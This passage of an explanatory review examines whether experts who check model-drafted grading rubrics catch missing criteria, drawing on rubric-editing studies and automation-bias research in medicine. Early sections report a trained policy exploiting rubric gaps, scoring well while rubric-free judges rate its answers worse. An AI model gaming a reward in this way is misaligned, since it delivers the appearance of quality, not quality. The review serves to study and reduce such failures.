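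### Would expert-written rubrics have prevented this?

The training rubrics came from RubricHub, a collection that models generated automatically from reference answers. So the results show what can go wrong with model-written rubrics, but not that experts would have done better. The ideal experiment would train the same policy on expert-written rubrics for the same questions. The Scale AI team didn't do this, but they did repeat their analysis on HealthBench's physician-written rubrics.

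| | RubricHub (model-written) | HealthBench (physician-written) |
|---|---|---|
| Weight for including something | 90.2% | 76.1% |
| Weight for avoiding something | 8.6% | 22.5% |
| Rubric favors trained model, rubric-free judges favor original | 70% | 33% |
| Change in overall rating without a rubric | −1.02 | −0.24 |

The physicians' rubrics were more balanced, and verdicts based on them differed from those of the rubric-free judges about half as often. But most of their weight still went to including things, so expert-written rubrics seem to have a milder form of the same weakness. The comparison is imperfect because the questions were different and the policy had not trained on the physicians' rubrics. If it had, it might have learned to exploit those too.

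The imbalance would arise partly with any author, because even a doctor who can list the facts an answer should contain can't list every way it might be misleading, padded or subtly false. A general criterion such as "contains no incorrect medical statements" covers many of these faults at once, but it gives the judge model much more work, since the model has to check every claim instead of looking for one. Criteria like this carried 3.6% of the weight in the RubricHub rubrics, and training improved the policy's performance on them by only about 3 percentage points.

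HealthBench also provides some evidence in favor of the model-written rubrics. The policy trained with the stronger judge improved from 0.21 to 0.32 on the physicians' criteria. It had learned to do more of what physicians asked for, even though the rubric-free judges rated its answers slightly worse overall. Either the physicians' rubrics also gave too little weight to brevity and accuracy, or the judges gave too little credit for completeness. We can't tell which from this study, but having physicians compare the answers directly would help.

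### What a spurious criterion does instead

A spurious criterion teaches the policy to do something specific that nobody needs, such as naming an enzyme in the warfarin example. The damage is limited because a good answer that leaves the enzyme out can lose no more than that criterion's share of the weight. It is also fairly easy to notice, since someone who reads a few dozen answers will wonder why they all name the same enzyme. But the same reader might not notice if the answers had stopped asking about head injuries.

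The rubric sets no such limit on the effect of an omission. An answer can be arbitrarily wrong, long or dangerous in a respect the rubric doesn't list and still score 1.0. This is the main reason to think that omissions are the more serious fault in training, and that an expert who only deletes bad criteria leaves the larger problem in place.

This isn't true in every case, though. Many spurious criteria together can make answers longer and less relevant, much as the Scale AI rubrics did. Some also penalize good behavior directly. The user who gave no interest rate needed an answer that asked for one, but the draft rubric required a calculation, so that answer lost. Deleting the requirement would have helped more than adding a minor criterion about formatting. But the expert would still have had to add a criterion for asking about the rate before training could reward it.

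## What do experts change when they are handed a draft?

In the few studies that logged their edits, experts who reviewed model-written rubrics mostly deleted or reworded criteria and seldom added any. Contractors did much the same with CriticGPT's comments. The one striking exception is a surgeon who added 30 criteria to 52 rubrics. There is good evidence that an expert who mainly deletes criteria can make a rubric considerably more useful.

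### What reviewers took out

In *Towards a Human-in-the-Loop Framework for Reliable Patch Evaluation*, Shi, Wei and colleagues (2025) had Gemini 2.5 Pro draft rubrics for 50 software bugs at Google, using each bug's report and a correct fix. A judge model would use each rubric to decide whether a proposed repair, or patch, fixed the bug, since a patch can pass the automatic tests without fixing it. One developer edited each draft and explained the changes, and a second confirmed them. The developers were six of the paper's authors.

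The experts revised 44 of the 50 draft rubrics, but the median revision came to only 14% of the draft's length. They deleted something from 39 rubrics, reworded something in 14 and added something to three. In 31 rubrics they removed demands that a correct patch didn't have to meet, such as unnecessary tests or comments. In ten they loosened requirements that fitted only the original fix, and in nine they corrected errors, including invented explanations of the bug.

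The team then had a judge model assess 115 patches with each version of the rubrics and compared its verdicts with the consensus of three human raters.

| Judge model's verdicts | Draft rubrics | Edited rubrics |
|---|---|---|
| Valid patches accepted, out of 44 (derived) | 29 | 41 |
| Invalid patches accepted, out of 71 (partly derived) | about 19 | 22 |
| Verdicts matching the raters' | 70% | 78% |

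With the draft rubrics, the judge rejected many good patches because they differed from the original fix. The edits largely solved that problem, but the judge still accepted about as many bad patches as before. When a rubric omits a requirement, the judge tends to accept bad patches, because a patch can't fail a requirement that isn't listed. Omissions aren't the only cause, though. Shi and colleagues found that the judge often overlooked requirements that were in the rubric.

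The comparison favors the edited rubrics because the human raters also used them to reach their verdicts, and a judge working from the same list as the raters was likely to agree with them more. The raters could easily have missed any requirement that an edited rubric lacked, so this test would reveal few omissions.

At least one kind of deletion may have been a mistake. Developers removed several demands as superfluous, including that "changes must be minimal". Nine of the judge's 25 disagreements with the raters concerned patches that changed more than they needed to, and the raters disagreed among themselves about nine patches for the same reason. Shi and colleagues now suggest a general rule that such patches are invalid. The original criterion was vague, but the rubrics did need a rule about unnecessary changes.

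Shi and colleagues infer that the drafts were wordy rather than incomplete, because the developers rarely added to them. This is plausible, since the drafting model had a correct fix to work from. But the developers would also have added little if they had failed to notice what was missing.

An earlier part of the study gives some reason to suspect this. Three of the authors each wrote their own rubrics for five bugs and used them to judge 52 patches. Their verdicts had a kappa of only 0.31, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They interpreted the causes of bugs differently and disagreed about what a patch had to do beyond fixing the error. If developers have such different requirements in mind, we might expect them to add something to more than three drafts in 50.

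### What reviewers added

*CLR-voyance* (Nagar, Kaliya-Perumal and colleagues, 2026), a project that trains models to advise hospital doctors, provides the most detailed log of experts' edits. The team split records of hospital stays into an earlier and a later part. A model given both parts wrote a question about what the doctors should do next, a reference answer and a rubric of about ten criteria.

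Two orthopedic surgeons reviewed rubrics for patients with spine problems, and two family-medicine doctors reviewed rubrics for patients with obesity. They could see each patient's whole record and the reference answer. They marked each criterion as suitable or unsuitable, and could reword, reorder and add criteria. The instructions compared the work to setting an exam and told the doctors to add anything important that the rubric lacked. However, the form required a verdict on every listed criterion before they could continue, and had no required step for adding missing ones.

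| | First surgeon | Second surgeon | Two family doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rubrics reviewed | 52 | 51 | 127 |
| Criteria marked unsuitable | about 136 (derived) | 51 | about 82 (derived) |
| Criteria reworded | 33 | 5 | 0 |
| Criteria added | 30 | 0 | 0 |

The spine group marked 16.9% of the draft criteria as unsuitable, compared with 6.0% in the obesity group, and made all 38 rewordings and all 30 additions. Nagar and colleagues suggest that the family doctors in the obesity group were more conservative because of their specialty. But most of the difference comes from one surgeon in the spine group. The other surgeon reviewed almost as many rubrics from the same pool of cases and added no criteria. With only two doctors in each group, we can't separate the effect of the specialty from that of the individual.

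The first surgeon added criteria to 17 rubrics, and in about 12 of them put a new criterion at the top of the list. The additions were often substantial. Eight required a clinical examination as the first step, and seven concerned care after an operation, such as preventing blood clots or planning pain relief. A few were about the format of the answer. The drafting model had left these points out even though it had access to information about what happened to the patient later.

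Reading an answer may have helped the surgeon notice the missing criteria. After reviewing a rubric, the doctors used it to grade a model's answer, and they could still change the rubric before submitting it. The answer already met 25 of the 30 added criteria. Nagar and colleagues take this to mean that the gaps were in the rubrics and not in the answer. The surgeon could also have seen a good point in the answer and realised that the rubric didn't reward it.

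If so, showing reviewers an answer helps them add criteria, but it won't help much with a requirement missing from both the rubric and the answer. A criterion that nearly every answer already meets also gives the policy little to learn from, though it may help preserve good behavior during training.

The surgeon added an average of 0.58 criteria per rubric, and the average for all four doctors was 0.13. The surgeon's figure is close to the 0.55 additions per person that Bond and colleagues found when they only asked business students to review their lists and add anything missing. Nobody established how many criteria the drafts lacked, so the doctors' averages are not add rates.

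The doctors also kept only 27 of the 71 criteria with negative weights (38%), compared with 89% of draft criteria overall. This could be a serious loss, given how badly a policy can behave when its rubrics barely cover what to avoid.

The form may also have caused this, because it hid the weights. The instructions described each criterion as something that had to be present in the answer, so a doctor who saw a harmful action listed without its minus sign would have had good reason to mark it unsuitable. Hiding the weights could also conceal errors in them. One rubric printed in the paper gives a negative weight to mentioning appropriate doses, and a doctor who saw only the wording would probably have approved it.

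Nagar and colleagues report that the doctors almost always reordered the criteria to put clinical content first. In the obesity group, 96% of the finished rubrics began with a criterion about accuracy. But the team had designed the drafts to begin that way, so we can't learn much from this figure about how often the doctors moved criteria. Reordering had no effect on the scores, because the weights stayed the same.

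### What reviewers let through

Experts accepted the most in a project where the model had to invent the least. *JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, 2026) adapted part of HealthBench, the medical test with physician-written rubrics, for use in Japan. Translation alone wasn't enough. In one conversation about chest pain, the translated rubric still required the answer to give Brazilian emergency numbers.

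GPT-5.5 used web searches to propose a Japanese version of each criterion. Specialists compared the original, a plain translation and the model's proposal, then chose one of the two Japanese versions, wrote their own or deleted the criterion. They reviewed 1,030 criteria in 79 conversations. They adopted the model's proposal for 831 (80.7%), kept the plain translation for 149 (14.5%), wrote their own version of 45 (4.4%), deleted five and added only one new criterion.

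The 80.7% includes many easy decisions. In 364 of the 831 adopted proposals, the model had only translated the criterion. In 126 of the 831, its wording was identical to the plain translation. The specialists adopted 467 (89%) of the 526 criteria that the model had changed more substantially. They rewrote about 8% of the criteria whose content the model had reorganised, roughly twice the rate for the others.

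This is good evidence that a model can find the Japanese equivalent of a foreign helpline or guideline. It is much weaker evidence on whether experts would add what was missing from a new rubric. The physicians who wrote HealthBench had already decided what each answer should contain, and the team had told GPT-5.5 not to add, delete, merge or split criteria. The specialists could make these changes, but their main job was to fit an existing rubric to a different health system.

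Two other physicians then reviewed each criterion without knowing whether it came from the model, the translation or a specialist. They both approved 955 of the 1,020 criteria (93.6%), but they rarely objected to the same ones. They raised 68 objections in total, spread across at least 65 criteria, so they both objected to at most three.

When one physician saw a problem, the other nearly always approved the criterion. If each reviewer had objected to 3.3% of the criteria at random, both would have approved about 93.5% of them (0.967 × 0.967), which is almost exactly the share they did approve. Consistent with this, Hisada and colleagues report a kappa near zero, which they attribute to how rare objections were. They interpret the approvals as a sign that the specialists had done good work, not that the reviewers were consistent with each other.

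Objections were more common for some kinds of wording than others.

| Source of the wording | Criteria reviewed | At least one objection |
|---|---|---|
| Model's proposal | 825 | 41 (5.0%) |
| Plain translation | 149 | 21 (14.1%) |
| Specialist's rewrite | 45 | 3 (6.7%) |

The rate was probably high among plain translations partly because they preserved mistakes in the original rubrics. Roughly a third of the problems the reviewers found came from HealthBench itself. One criterion read "Uses heavily technical terms like." Another took away eight points for explaining what to do while emergency services are arriving, which is good advice. A model rewriting a criterion could complete a broken sentence or clarify a vague one, but it was instructed to leave the weights unchanged.

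If we treat the criteria as independent, the gap of nine percentage points is about three times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. But it doesn't show that the model's versions were better than plain translations of the same criteria. The specialists chose which translations to keep, and may have kept them where the model's proposal was poor or the original criterion was awkward. A fair test would have reviewers judge both versions of each criterion.

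The approval rates don't measure the quality of the model's raw drafts either. Hisada and colleagues point out that the second reviewers saw the criteria only after a specialist had selected and edited them. There are also too few specialist rewrites to tell whether they were better or worse than the adopted proposals.

A rubric about postnatal depression shows how a specialist can miss a mistake that is visible in its text. The user was breastfeeding, taking an antidepressant and feeling groggy. One criterion awarded seven points for suggesting that she split or skip doses, while another deducted ten for recommending such changes without telling her to consult her psychiatrist first. GPT-5.5 had flagged the contradiction. The specialist rewrote a nearby criterion about caffeine but left the seven-point one unchanged. After a second reviewer objected, the team changed that criterion's weight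 to minus ten.

Some mistakes were hard to see because the model had made them look Japanese. The reviewers found five criteria that still relied on foreign assumptions, and all five included a Japanese term. In some, the model had inserted the name of a Japanese institution that didn't offer the service in question.

The second reviewers apparently made more structural changes than the specialists. The final version adds ten criteria and drops 18 of the originals, but the specialists made only one of these additions and five of the deletions. Some of the new criteria probably came from splitting old ones, so they may not all cover something the originals missed. But the second reviewers were also grading a real answer as they read each rubric, like the surgeon in the hospital study, which may have helped them notice what needed to change.

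### How close are model rubrics to the experts' own?

A log of edits doesn't show what the experts would have written without the draft. Shah and colleagues came close to testing this in their work on AI-written medical notes, because clinicians could start with either an empty rubric or one that was filled in. But the researchers don't compare the results by starting point. The clinicians also seem to have chosen their own starting point, so a difference might have reflected which clinicians preferred a draft rather than the draft's effect.

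They did compare the clinicians' rubrics with rubrics that OpenAI's o3 model wrote alone. For each case, two clinicians' rubrics and o3's ranked the same ten notes. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two rankings are identical, 0 if unrelated and −1 if reversed. With no ties, a tau of 0.5 means two rubrics put three-quarters of the pairs of notes in the same order.

| Median tau | Clinician and clinician | Clinician and o3 |
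|---|---|---|
| First four versions of the note-writing system | 0.47–0.57 | 0.34–0.44 |
| Last three versions | 0.38–0.43 | 0.42–0.46 |

On the later notes, o3's rubrics agreed with a clinician's about as well as another clinician's did, partly because the notes had improved. The median score rose from about 84% to 95%, which left smaller differences between notes for the clinicians to agree on. Shah and colleagues also credit improvement in the model's rubrics, but their cost figures list only one o3 rubric per case, so the rubrics apparently stayed the same while the notes changed.

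Some of the agreement came from the requirement that every rubric include one criterion about completeness and one about not repeating what was already in the patient's chart. Those were two of the five criteria in a typical clinician's rubric. If a model filled in the starter rubrics, those starters could also have made the clinicians' rubrics more like o3's.

Shah and colleagues caution that two rubrics can produce the same ranking while emphasizing different things, which is especially important when one rubric omits a criterion. In the warfarin example, rubrics with and without a criterion about head injury could rank ten answers identically if none of them asked about a blow to the head.

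### Can experts still improve a strong draft?

Experts may have less to contribute as drafts get better. HealthBench tested this in 2025 with answers to medical questions, not rubrics. Physicians tried to improve answers from two generations of models, and HealthBench scored the results with its own rubrics. The physicians improved on answers from models available in September 2024, but not on those from April 2025 models.

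This suggests that a doctor's edits can stop adding measurable value once a draft is good enough. But the scores reflect only what the rubrics reward, so they could miss some improvements, such as removing unnecessary detail. Writing a rubric also differs from answering a patient. A model could answer most questions well and still omit from its rubric a requirement that its answers usually meet.

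In *Editing with AI* (Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues, 2025), nine eye doctors in India answered 144 common questions about cataract surgery. For each question, one doctor wrote an answer from scratch, another edited a GPT-4o draft directly and a third told the model how to revise its draft. Other doctors then rated the answers without knowing which method had been used.

The doctors who could edit the drafts directly changed only 34 of 144 (24%), mostly to make them shorter. Answers from both editing groups got higher ratings for accuracy, completeness and safety than answers written from scratch. This may be partly because doctors writing from scratch kept their answers very short, at about 90 characters on average, compared with 335 for directly edited answers. One doctor said they constantly worried about forgetting something when writing from scratch.

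These ratings don't show that the editing helped. In the direct-editing group, 110 of the 144 answers were the model's own words, and nobody rated the original drafts. The drafts may have been better than the doctors' short answers before anyone edited them.

Additions were more common here than in the rubric studies. Across both kinds of editing, the researchers counted 43 additions of missing or context-specific information and 63 deletions. These doctors all performed at least ten cataract operations a week, so they probably knew what patients ask and what their own hospital advises, which might have made missing details easier to notice. An expert reviewing a rubric for an unusual task may not have that familiarity.

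### What a high acceptance rate can mean

One of the eye doctors would have told patients to wait two weeks before washing their hair, but left in the draft's advice to wait one, explaining that the draft was "not completely wrong". A log of edits would record this as acceptance, just as if the doctor had fully agreed.

A high acceptance rate can therefore mean either that the draft was good or that the reviewer let too much pass. Let g be the share of draft criteria that are good, and c the share of bad criteria that the reviewer rejects. If the reviewer keeps every good criterion, then

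acceptance rate = g + (1 − g)(1 − c)

The family doctors in the hospital study accepted 94% of the draft criteria. If they accepted every good criterion, this rate could mean that 94% of the criteria were good and the doctors rejected all the bad ones, leaving none in the finished rubrics. It could also mean that only 70% were good and the doctors rejected one bad criterion in five (0.70 + 0.30 × 0.80 = 0.94), in which case about a quarter of the criteria in the finished rubrics are bad (0.24/0.94).

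The formula doesn't count missing criteria, and the experts in Gong and colleagues' study didn't vote on them either, because they were deciding whether to keep or delete each existing criterion. A reviewer could accept 94% of a rubric that covers only half of what the task needs.

The number of edits isn't a reliable measure of effort either. Neither of the two family doctors reworded or added any criteria. One wrote only one comment across 676 criteria. The other wrote at least 275 comments explaining verdicts on the model's answers, with detailed complaints about invented facts, rambling and unnecessary tests. This second doctor was evidently reading closely, so carelessness doesn't convincingly explain why they made no edits.

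That doctor may have thought the rubrics required enough. The same doctor wanted answers to get to the point sooner and objected to ordering every possible test when resources are limited. The surgeon who added 30 criteria took the opposite view, that a decision-support tool should be comprehensive because missing something could be medical negligence. Two careful reviewers with these views could treat the same draft very differently, even if neither deferred to the model.

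A low acceptance rate is also hard to interpret. The developers at Google changed 88% of the drafts they were given, so they were clearly not approving them automatically, and their edits helped the judge recognise valid patches. But they added something to only three rubrics, and we don't know whether the other 47 were complete. To find out, we would need to know what the same developers would have listed without seeing the drafts.

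## Does seeing a draft make an expert less likely to notice what it lacks?

It probably does to some extent, although there seems to be no direct test with rubrics. In the closest experiment, on breast-cancer screening, people using a computer aid caught fewer of the cancers that the aid had missed than other people did without it. Most other research on deference to AI is about accepting bad suggestions, which is a different mistake.

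In the earlier 20-criterion example, the draft lacked ten needed criteria, and the expert working alone would have listed five of them. If she reads the draft and adds only two of those five, an edit log shows two useful additions but not the three she would have listed without the draft.

Let u be the share of the draft's omissions that she would have listed without seeing it, here 0.5. Her add rate, a, is 0.2. If a is lower than u, the draft has made her less likely to notice what it lacks. A draft could also give her new ideas, which would make a higher than u. Even when a is lower, the finished rubric isn't necessarily worse than one she would write alone, because the draft also supplies criteria she would have forgotten.

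Accepting a spurious criterion is a different error from overlooking a missing one, and something that helps experts reject bad criteria may not help them notice omissions.

### Cancers that the computer missed

Computer-aided detection software marks suspicious areas on a mammogram, an X-ray of the breast. A trained film reader then decides whether to recall the patient for more tests. *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2004) reports a study of what happens when the software misses a cancer. The researchers chose 60 cases, including 30 cancers, only ten of which the software had marked correctly. Twenty readers saw the cases with the software's marks. Later, 19 other readers with similar experience saw them without the marks.

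| Cancers that readers recalled | With the aid | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly marked (10 cancers) | 81% | 90% |
| Marked only in the wrong place (11) | 53% | 66% |
| Not marked at all (9) | 21% | 46% |
| All 30 | 52% | 68% |

Six of the cancers were probably invisible on the films. Excluding those six, readers recalled 33% of the unmarked cancers with the aid and 54% without it. For cancers marked in the wrong place, the figures were 55% and 67%.

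Alberdi and colleagues suggest that readers may have searched less carefully when they saw no marks, or may have noticed something ambiguous and taken the lack of a mark as reassurance. Both could happen with a rubric. A doctor reviewing the warfarin draft might never think of a head injury, or she might think of it and decide it can't matter much because the draft doesn't mention it. *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection* reports an experiment in which people were more likely to mistake a cancer for a harmless mass when the computer had put a mark in the wrong place. So an aid can affect how people judge what they find as well as where they look.

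Readers were told to examine the films as usual before looking at the marks, but they didn't have to record a decision first. If the aid did cause the drop, asking readers to look first wasn't enough to prevent it.

The size of the effect is quite uncertain. The researchers added the group without the aid only after seeing surprisingly poor results from the group with it, so they couldn't assign readers at random. Readers without the aid did better even on the correctly marked cancers, where the aid should have helped, and they recalled slightly more healthy patients (14% compared with 10%). Neither difference was statistically significant, but these readers may have been more willing to recall patients in general. The odds of recall with the aid were 0.42 times the odds without it for the visible unmarked cancers, and 0.47 times for the correctly marked ones. Because these ratios are similar,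 a general difference between the groups could explain much of the gap on unmarked cancers.

It was also reasonable for the readers to trust the software. All who used it had taken part in an earlier trial, in which at most a quarter of the unmarked cases were cancers. Nobody had warned them that the proportion in the new set was higher, at a third.

In that earlier trial, 50 readers each saw the same 180 cases with and without the aid, which avoids the problem of comparing different groups. The trial found no significant overall effect. But *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions* (Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues, 2013) reanalysed the data and found signs of opposite effects that cancelled out. With the aid, the 44 less skilled readers recalled more of the 45 easier cancers, by 1.6 percentage points, while the six most skilled recalled fewer of the 15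 difficult ones, by 14.5 points (95% interval 3.4 to 25.7).

The software had correctly marked 37 of the 45 easier cancers but only 4 of the 15 difficult ones, so it helped least where people needed it most. Drafts may have the same weakness if models omit the same criteria that experts find hard to think of.

The evidence that the aid harmed the best readers is weak. Povyakalo and colleagues chose the dividing lines after looking at the results, and found no significant effect when they grouped the cancers by whether the aid had marked them correctly. They also identified the six top readers by their scores without the aid, so some had probably been lucky and would have done worse on another reading anyway. The researchers considered this problem and thought it had little influence.

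Later laboratory studies found a similar pattern of over-reliance. In *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, people missed fewer cancers when the computer's mark was correct, but missed many when it was wrong or absent. People who saw the marks automatically missed fewer cancers overall than those who could choose whether to see them (26% versus 32%), but raised more false alarms (30% versus 17%). An aid can therefore reduce total misses even if people are poor at finding what it fails to mark.

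### How close is a mammogram to a rubric?

In both jobs, a specialist reviews a machine's suggestions and is supposed to look for what they miss. But a draft rubric always contains many criteria, so it is more like a film with marks in the wrong places than an unmarked film. The gap between the groups was 13 points for wrongly marked films, about half the gap for unmarked ones. The real effect may have been larger, because readers got credit for catching the cancer even if a wrong mark was their reason for recalling the patient.

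Part of the effect may be specific to images. Patterson and Kunar (2024), in *The message matters*, point out that marks drawn on a mammogram capture attention and cover some of the tissue, so they tested a written message beside the image. A rubric criterion doesn't hide anything in this way.

In other respects, a draft might affect an expert more. A film reader can search the whole image, where most of the missed cancers were visible, but a missing criterion appears nowhere in the draft. Film readers also know their job is to search, while many rubric reviewers are mainly asked to check a list.

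*For the record*, a review of AI-drafted clinical notes, describes a similar difficulty with text. Human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%, but omissions may be harder for reviewers to find. *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting* found that radiologists worked faster with AI-drafted reports and kept up their clinical quality. But the study wasn't randomised, and it couldn't directly compare an edited draft with a report written independently from the same image.

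### Experts who start from a model's list

A small study of policy experts is closer in form to reviewing a rubric. In *The LLM Effect*, Choi, Akter and colleagues (2024) asked four experts to read interviews about AI policy in India and list the topics they covered. Two of them also received a list of 22 topics from GPT-4. These two mostly grouped or removed the model's topics and seldom added new ones, much like the contractors who reviewed CriticGPT's comments and most of the clinicians who reviewed draft rubrics.

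The pair with the model's list agreed on 12 topics, while the unaided pair agreed on 27. All four experts then settled on a final list of 20, including five that the model's list didn't cover at all. One of the five, policing and surveillance, took up only a small part of the interviews, but the experts insisted on keeping it.

The difference between 12 and 27 topics exaggerates how much seeing the model's list affected what each person noticed. Working separately, the two experts with the list named 14 and 12 topics, and the two without it named 14 and 21. The pair without the list then kept every topic either of them had named, while the other pair merged more of theirs. Each group had only two people, who read assigned transcripts, so one thorough expert could account for the remaining gap.

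In the second part of the study, each expert labelled the paragraphs of two new transcripts, one with the model's suggestions and one without. Their agreement with the model (kappa) averaged 0.44 without suggestions and 0.72 with them. They also worked more than twice as fast with suggestions. This shows that people with specialist knowledge can defer to a model too, though the study had only four experts.

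### How far do people move towards a suggestion?

*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) found a similar shift in a much larger, preregistered experiment with 410 crowdworkers and more than 7,000 annotations. In the main part, people read 200 quotes from conversations in New York about health and COVID-19 vaccination and chose from 20 labels, such as "Getting back to normal". Five people labelled each quote, and a label counted if at least three of them chose it.

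One group worked without help. The other three saw GPT-4's suggested labels as plain text, as text that identified the source as AI, or already highlighted on the form. Without suggestions, the majority chose 40% of the labels GPT-4 would have suggested. With suggestions, this rose to between 81% and 87%, depending on the format, even when the source was identified as AI.

The suggestions also changed what someone might conclude about the community. One label, for people who based their vaccine decisions on data, applied to four quotes in the unaided group and 19 in the group that saw suggestions as plain text. It went from the rarest of the personal motivations to tied for second most common.

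People didn't work faster with suggestions. They averaged 54 seconds per item without them and 66 to 79 seconds with them, though some of the extra time went on answering a question about whether the suggestions were helpful. They also became more confident in their answers, which could be a problem in rubric review because an expert who is confident in a draft has less reason to keep looking for gaps.

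The experiment mainly measures how readily people accept suggestions. All 20 labels were on the form in every condition, so people could see the ones GPT-4 hadn't suggested. An expert reviewing a rubric has no list of the criteria it might be missing. The task was also subjective, so the results don't show that the labels became less accurate. Schroeder and colleagues say domain experts might respond differently.

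### Scoring a model by standards it helped write

The same experiment shows how a model can look better than it is when it is scored against labels from people who have seen its suggestions. The researchers scored the same GPT-4 labels against two sets of human labels, using F1, which combines precision and recall into a number from 0 to 1. GPT-4's average score was 0.47 against the unaided group's labels and 0.79 against labels from people who had seen its suggestions. For the label "Health Education & Support", the score rose from 0.20 to 0.76.

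Choi and colleagues found the same effect with their experts. The model's precision averaged 44% against labels the experts chose alone and 71% against labels they chose after seeing its suggestions. Recall rose from 58% to 80%.

A team would have this problem if it judged a draft rubric by comparing it with the signed-off version, because the draft would look better the fewer omissions the expert noticed. The draft with 10 of the 20 needed criteria has a real recall of 50%. It would appear to cover 67% (10 of 15) if the expert added five of the missing criteria, 83% if she added two, and 100% if she added none.

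The problem can also affect how a team compares models' answers. Suppose model A drafted the warfarin rubric and then answered the question, leaving out the same things both times. Its answer meets all five valid criteria in the draft. Model B's answer leaves out the signs of bleeding but asks about a blow to the head and about numbness or trouble urinating. The complete rubric below adds the three missing criteria, each with a weight of 5.

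| Answer | Draft after the enzyme criterion is deleted | Complete rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 18/18 = 1.00 | 18/33 = 0.55 |
| Model B | 14/18 = 0.78 | 24/33 = 0.73 |

An expert who only deletes the enzyme criterion would approve a test that model A wins because the test omits what model A overlooked. A model has this advantage only when its rubrics and answers have the same gaps, which isn't always the case. In the hospital study, the model's answers already met most of the criteria that the surgeon added to the rubrics.

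Adding more reviewers may not solve the problem if they all see the same draft. In the crowdworker experiment, all five people unanimously chose 8% of GPT-4's labels when they saw no suggestions, but 38% when the labels were already highlighted. Much of that agreement came from the suggestions everyone had seen, so it is weaker evidence than usual that the labels are reliable.

### Doctors given wrong advice

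Trials with doctors provide strong evidence that wrong suggestions do harm. In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 physicians with 20 hours of AI training diagnosed six written cases. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. For a randomly chosen half of the physicians, the researchers had put serious errors into three of the six recommendations.

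Physicians with error-free advice scored 84.9% on average, and those whose advice contained errors in three cases scored 73.3%. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points. If the errors affected scores only on those three cases, the drop on them would have been about 28 points.

The researchers offered advice to both groups, so the trial can't show whether the flawed advice made physicians perform worse than they would have with no advice. A study of 223 health professionals suggests that it can. According to the review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, wrong AI advice lowered their accuracy well below its unaided level.

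These results are easier to apply to spurious criteria than to omissions. A doctor who accepts the wrong diagnosis usually gives up the right one, so the two errors happen together. But an expert who accepts a spurious criterion can still add one that the draft lacks.

### What reduces deference?

Experience seems to help people reject wrong suggestions. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The least experienced were right 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%, so even they got most of the cases with wrong suggestions wrong.

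Doctors can also be more sceptical of an AI system than of a colleague. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, second readers had about twice the odds of correcting a wrong first opinion when it came from AI rather than a person. Final accuracy was still lower when AI read first (80.8%) than when a person did (85.0%), because the AI raised more false alarms.

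Warnings can help if they tell people where to be careful. A 2026 trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, gave 72 physicians recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, half of which contained serious errors. One group also saw the model's benchmark accuracy and a traffic-light rating for each recommendation based on scores from three other models. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher, with a 95% interval of 1.4 to 13.9.

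General warnings may be less effective. In Google DeepMind's *Human-AI Complementarity*, every version of the fact-checking assistant carried a warning that its information could be misleading. People who saw all of its evidence, reasoning and verdict still relied on it too much. When the assistant was right, they were right 86% of the time, compared with 71.3% for people with no help, but when it was wrong, they did significantly worse than unaided people. Showing arguments for both sides prevented this harm but didn't improve accuracy, perhaps because the display was so long that people ignored it.

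The evidence-only display described earlier worked best, at least until people became more practised. DeepMind's wider safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), says that if an assistant gives people the answer with a persuasive explanation, they might always defer to it, which could remove the benefit of involving them.

Explanations can also help, though. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* found that physicians were better at identifying and correcting a model's errors when it explained the reasoning behind its diagnosis. This benefit may depend on whether the reader knows enough to check the reasoning.

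Most of these remedies help people judge suggestions they can see. A traffic light can mark a doubtful criterion, but not a missing one. A warning about omissions would be more relevant, and the business students who read that people usually forget half of their objectives added far more to their lists. A team could also adapt the evidence-only display by giving experts the guidelines or sample answers that a model had found, but not its list of criteria.

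Another option is to have experts write down their own criteria before they see the draft. *Human-AI Complementarity* cites earlier research showing that people over-relied on AI advice less when they had to make an initial decision before seeing it. The film readers had instructions to look at the mammograms first, but they had no written record of what they had seen. An expert with her own written list can still drop a criterion after reading the draft, but she would have to do so deliberately.

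## How can a team tell whether its experts' sign-off adds anything?

The most direct way is to have some experts review drafts while others write rubrics for the same tasks from scratch, then compare what the two groups include. Easier tests fit into normal work, such as removing a few good criteria from a draft and seeing whether the expert puts them back. All of these tests can miss a requirement that neither the model nor the experts think of, so a team should also look at how its rubrics score actual answers.

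### Assigning experts at random to write or review

Suppose a team picks 100 tasks and has a model draft a rubric for each. For every task, one expert reviews the draft and another writes a rubric without seeing it, and the team assigns these roles at random. Each expert should do both jobs, on different tasks, because experts vary so much. In the hospital study by Nagar and colleagues, one surgeon added 30 criteria while another who reviewed similar cases added none.

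A separate panel then decides which criteria each task needs. Its members should first write their own lists, then judge a shuffled list of all the criteria from the draft and the two experts' rubrics, without knowing who wrote which. Including a few made-up criteria would show whether the panel approves criteria too readily.

The table gives invented results for 1,000 needed criteria, ten per task.

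| Needed criteria included | Draft | Written from scratch | Reviewed draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Of the 600 in the draft | 600 | 360 | 600 |
| Of the 400 missing from the draft | 0 | 160 | 80 |
| Recall | 60% | 52% | 68% |

This is amplification, but the drafts also seem to have made experts less likely to notice what was missing. Experts who hadn't seen a draft named 160 of the missing criteria, while those who reviewed the drafts named only 80.

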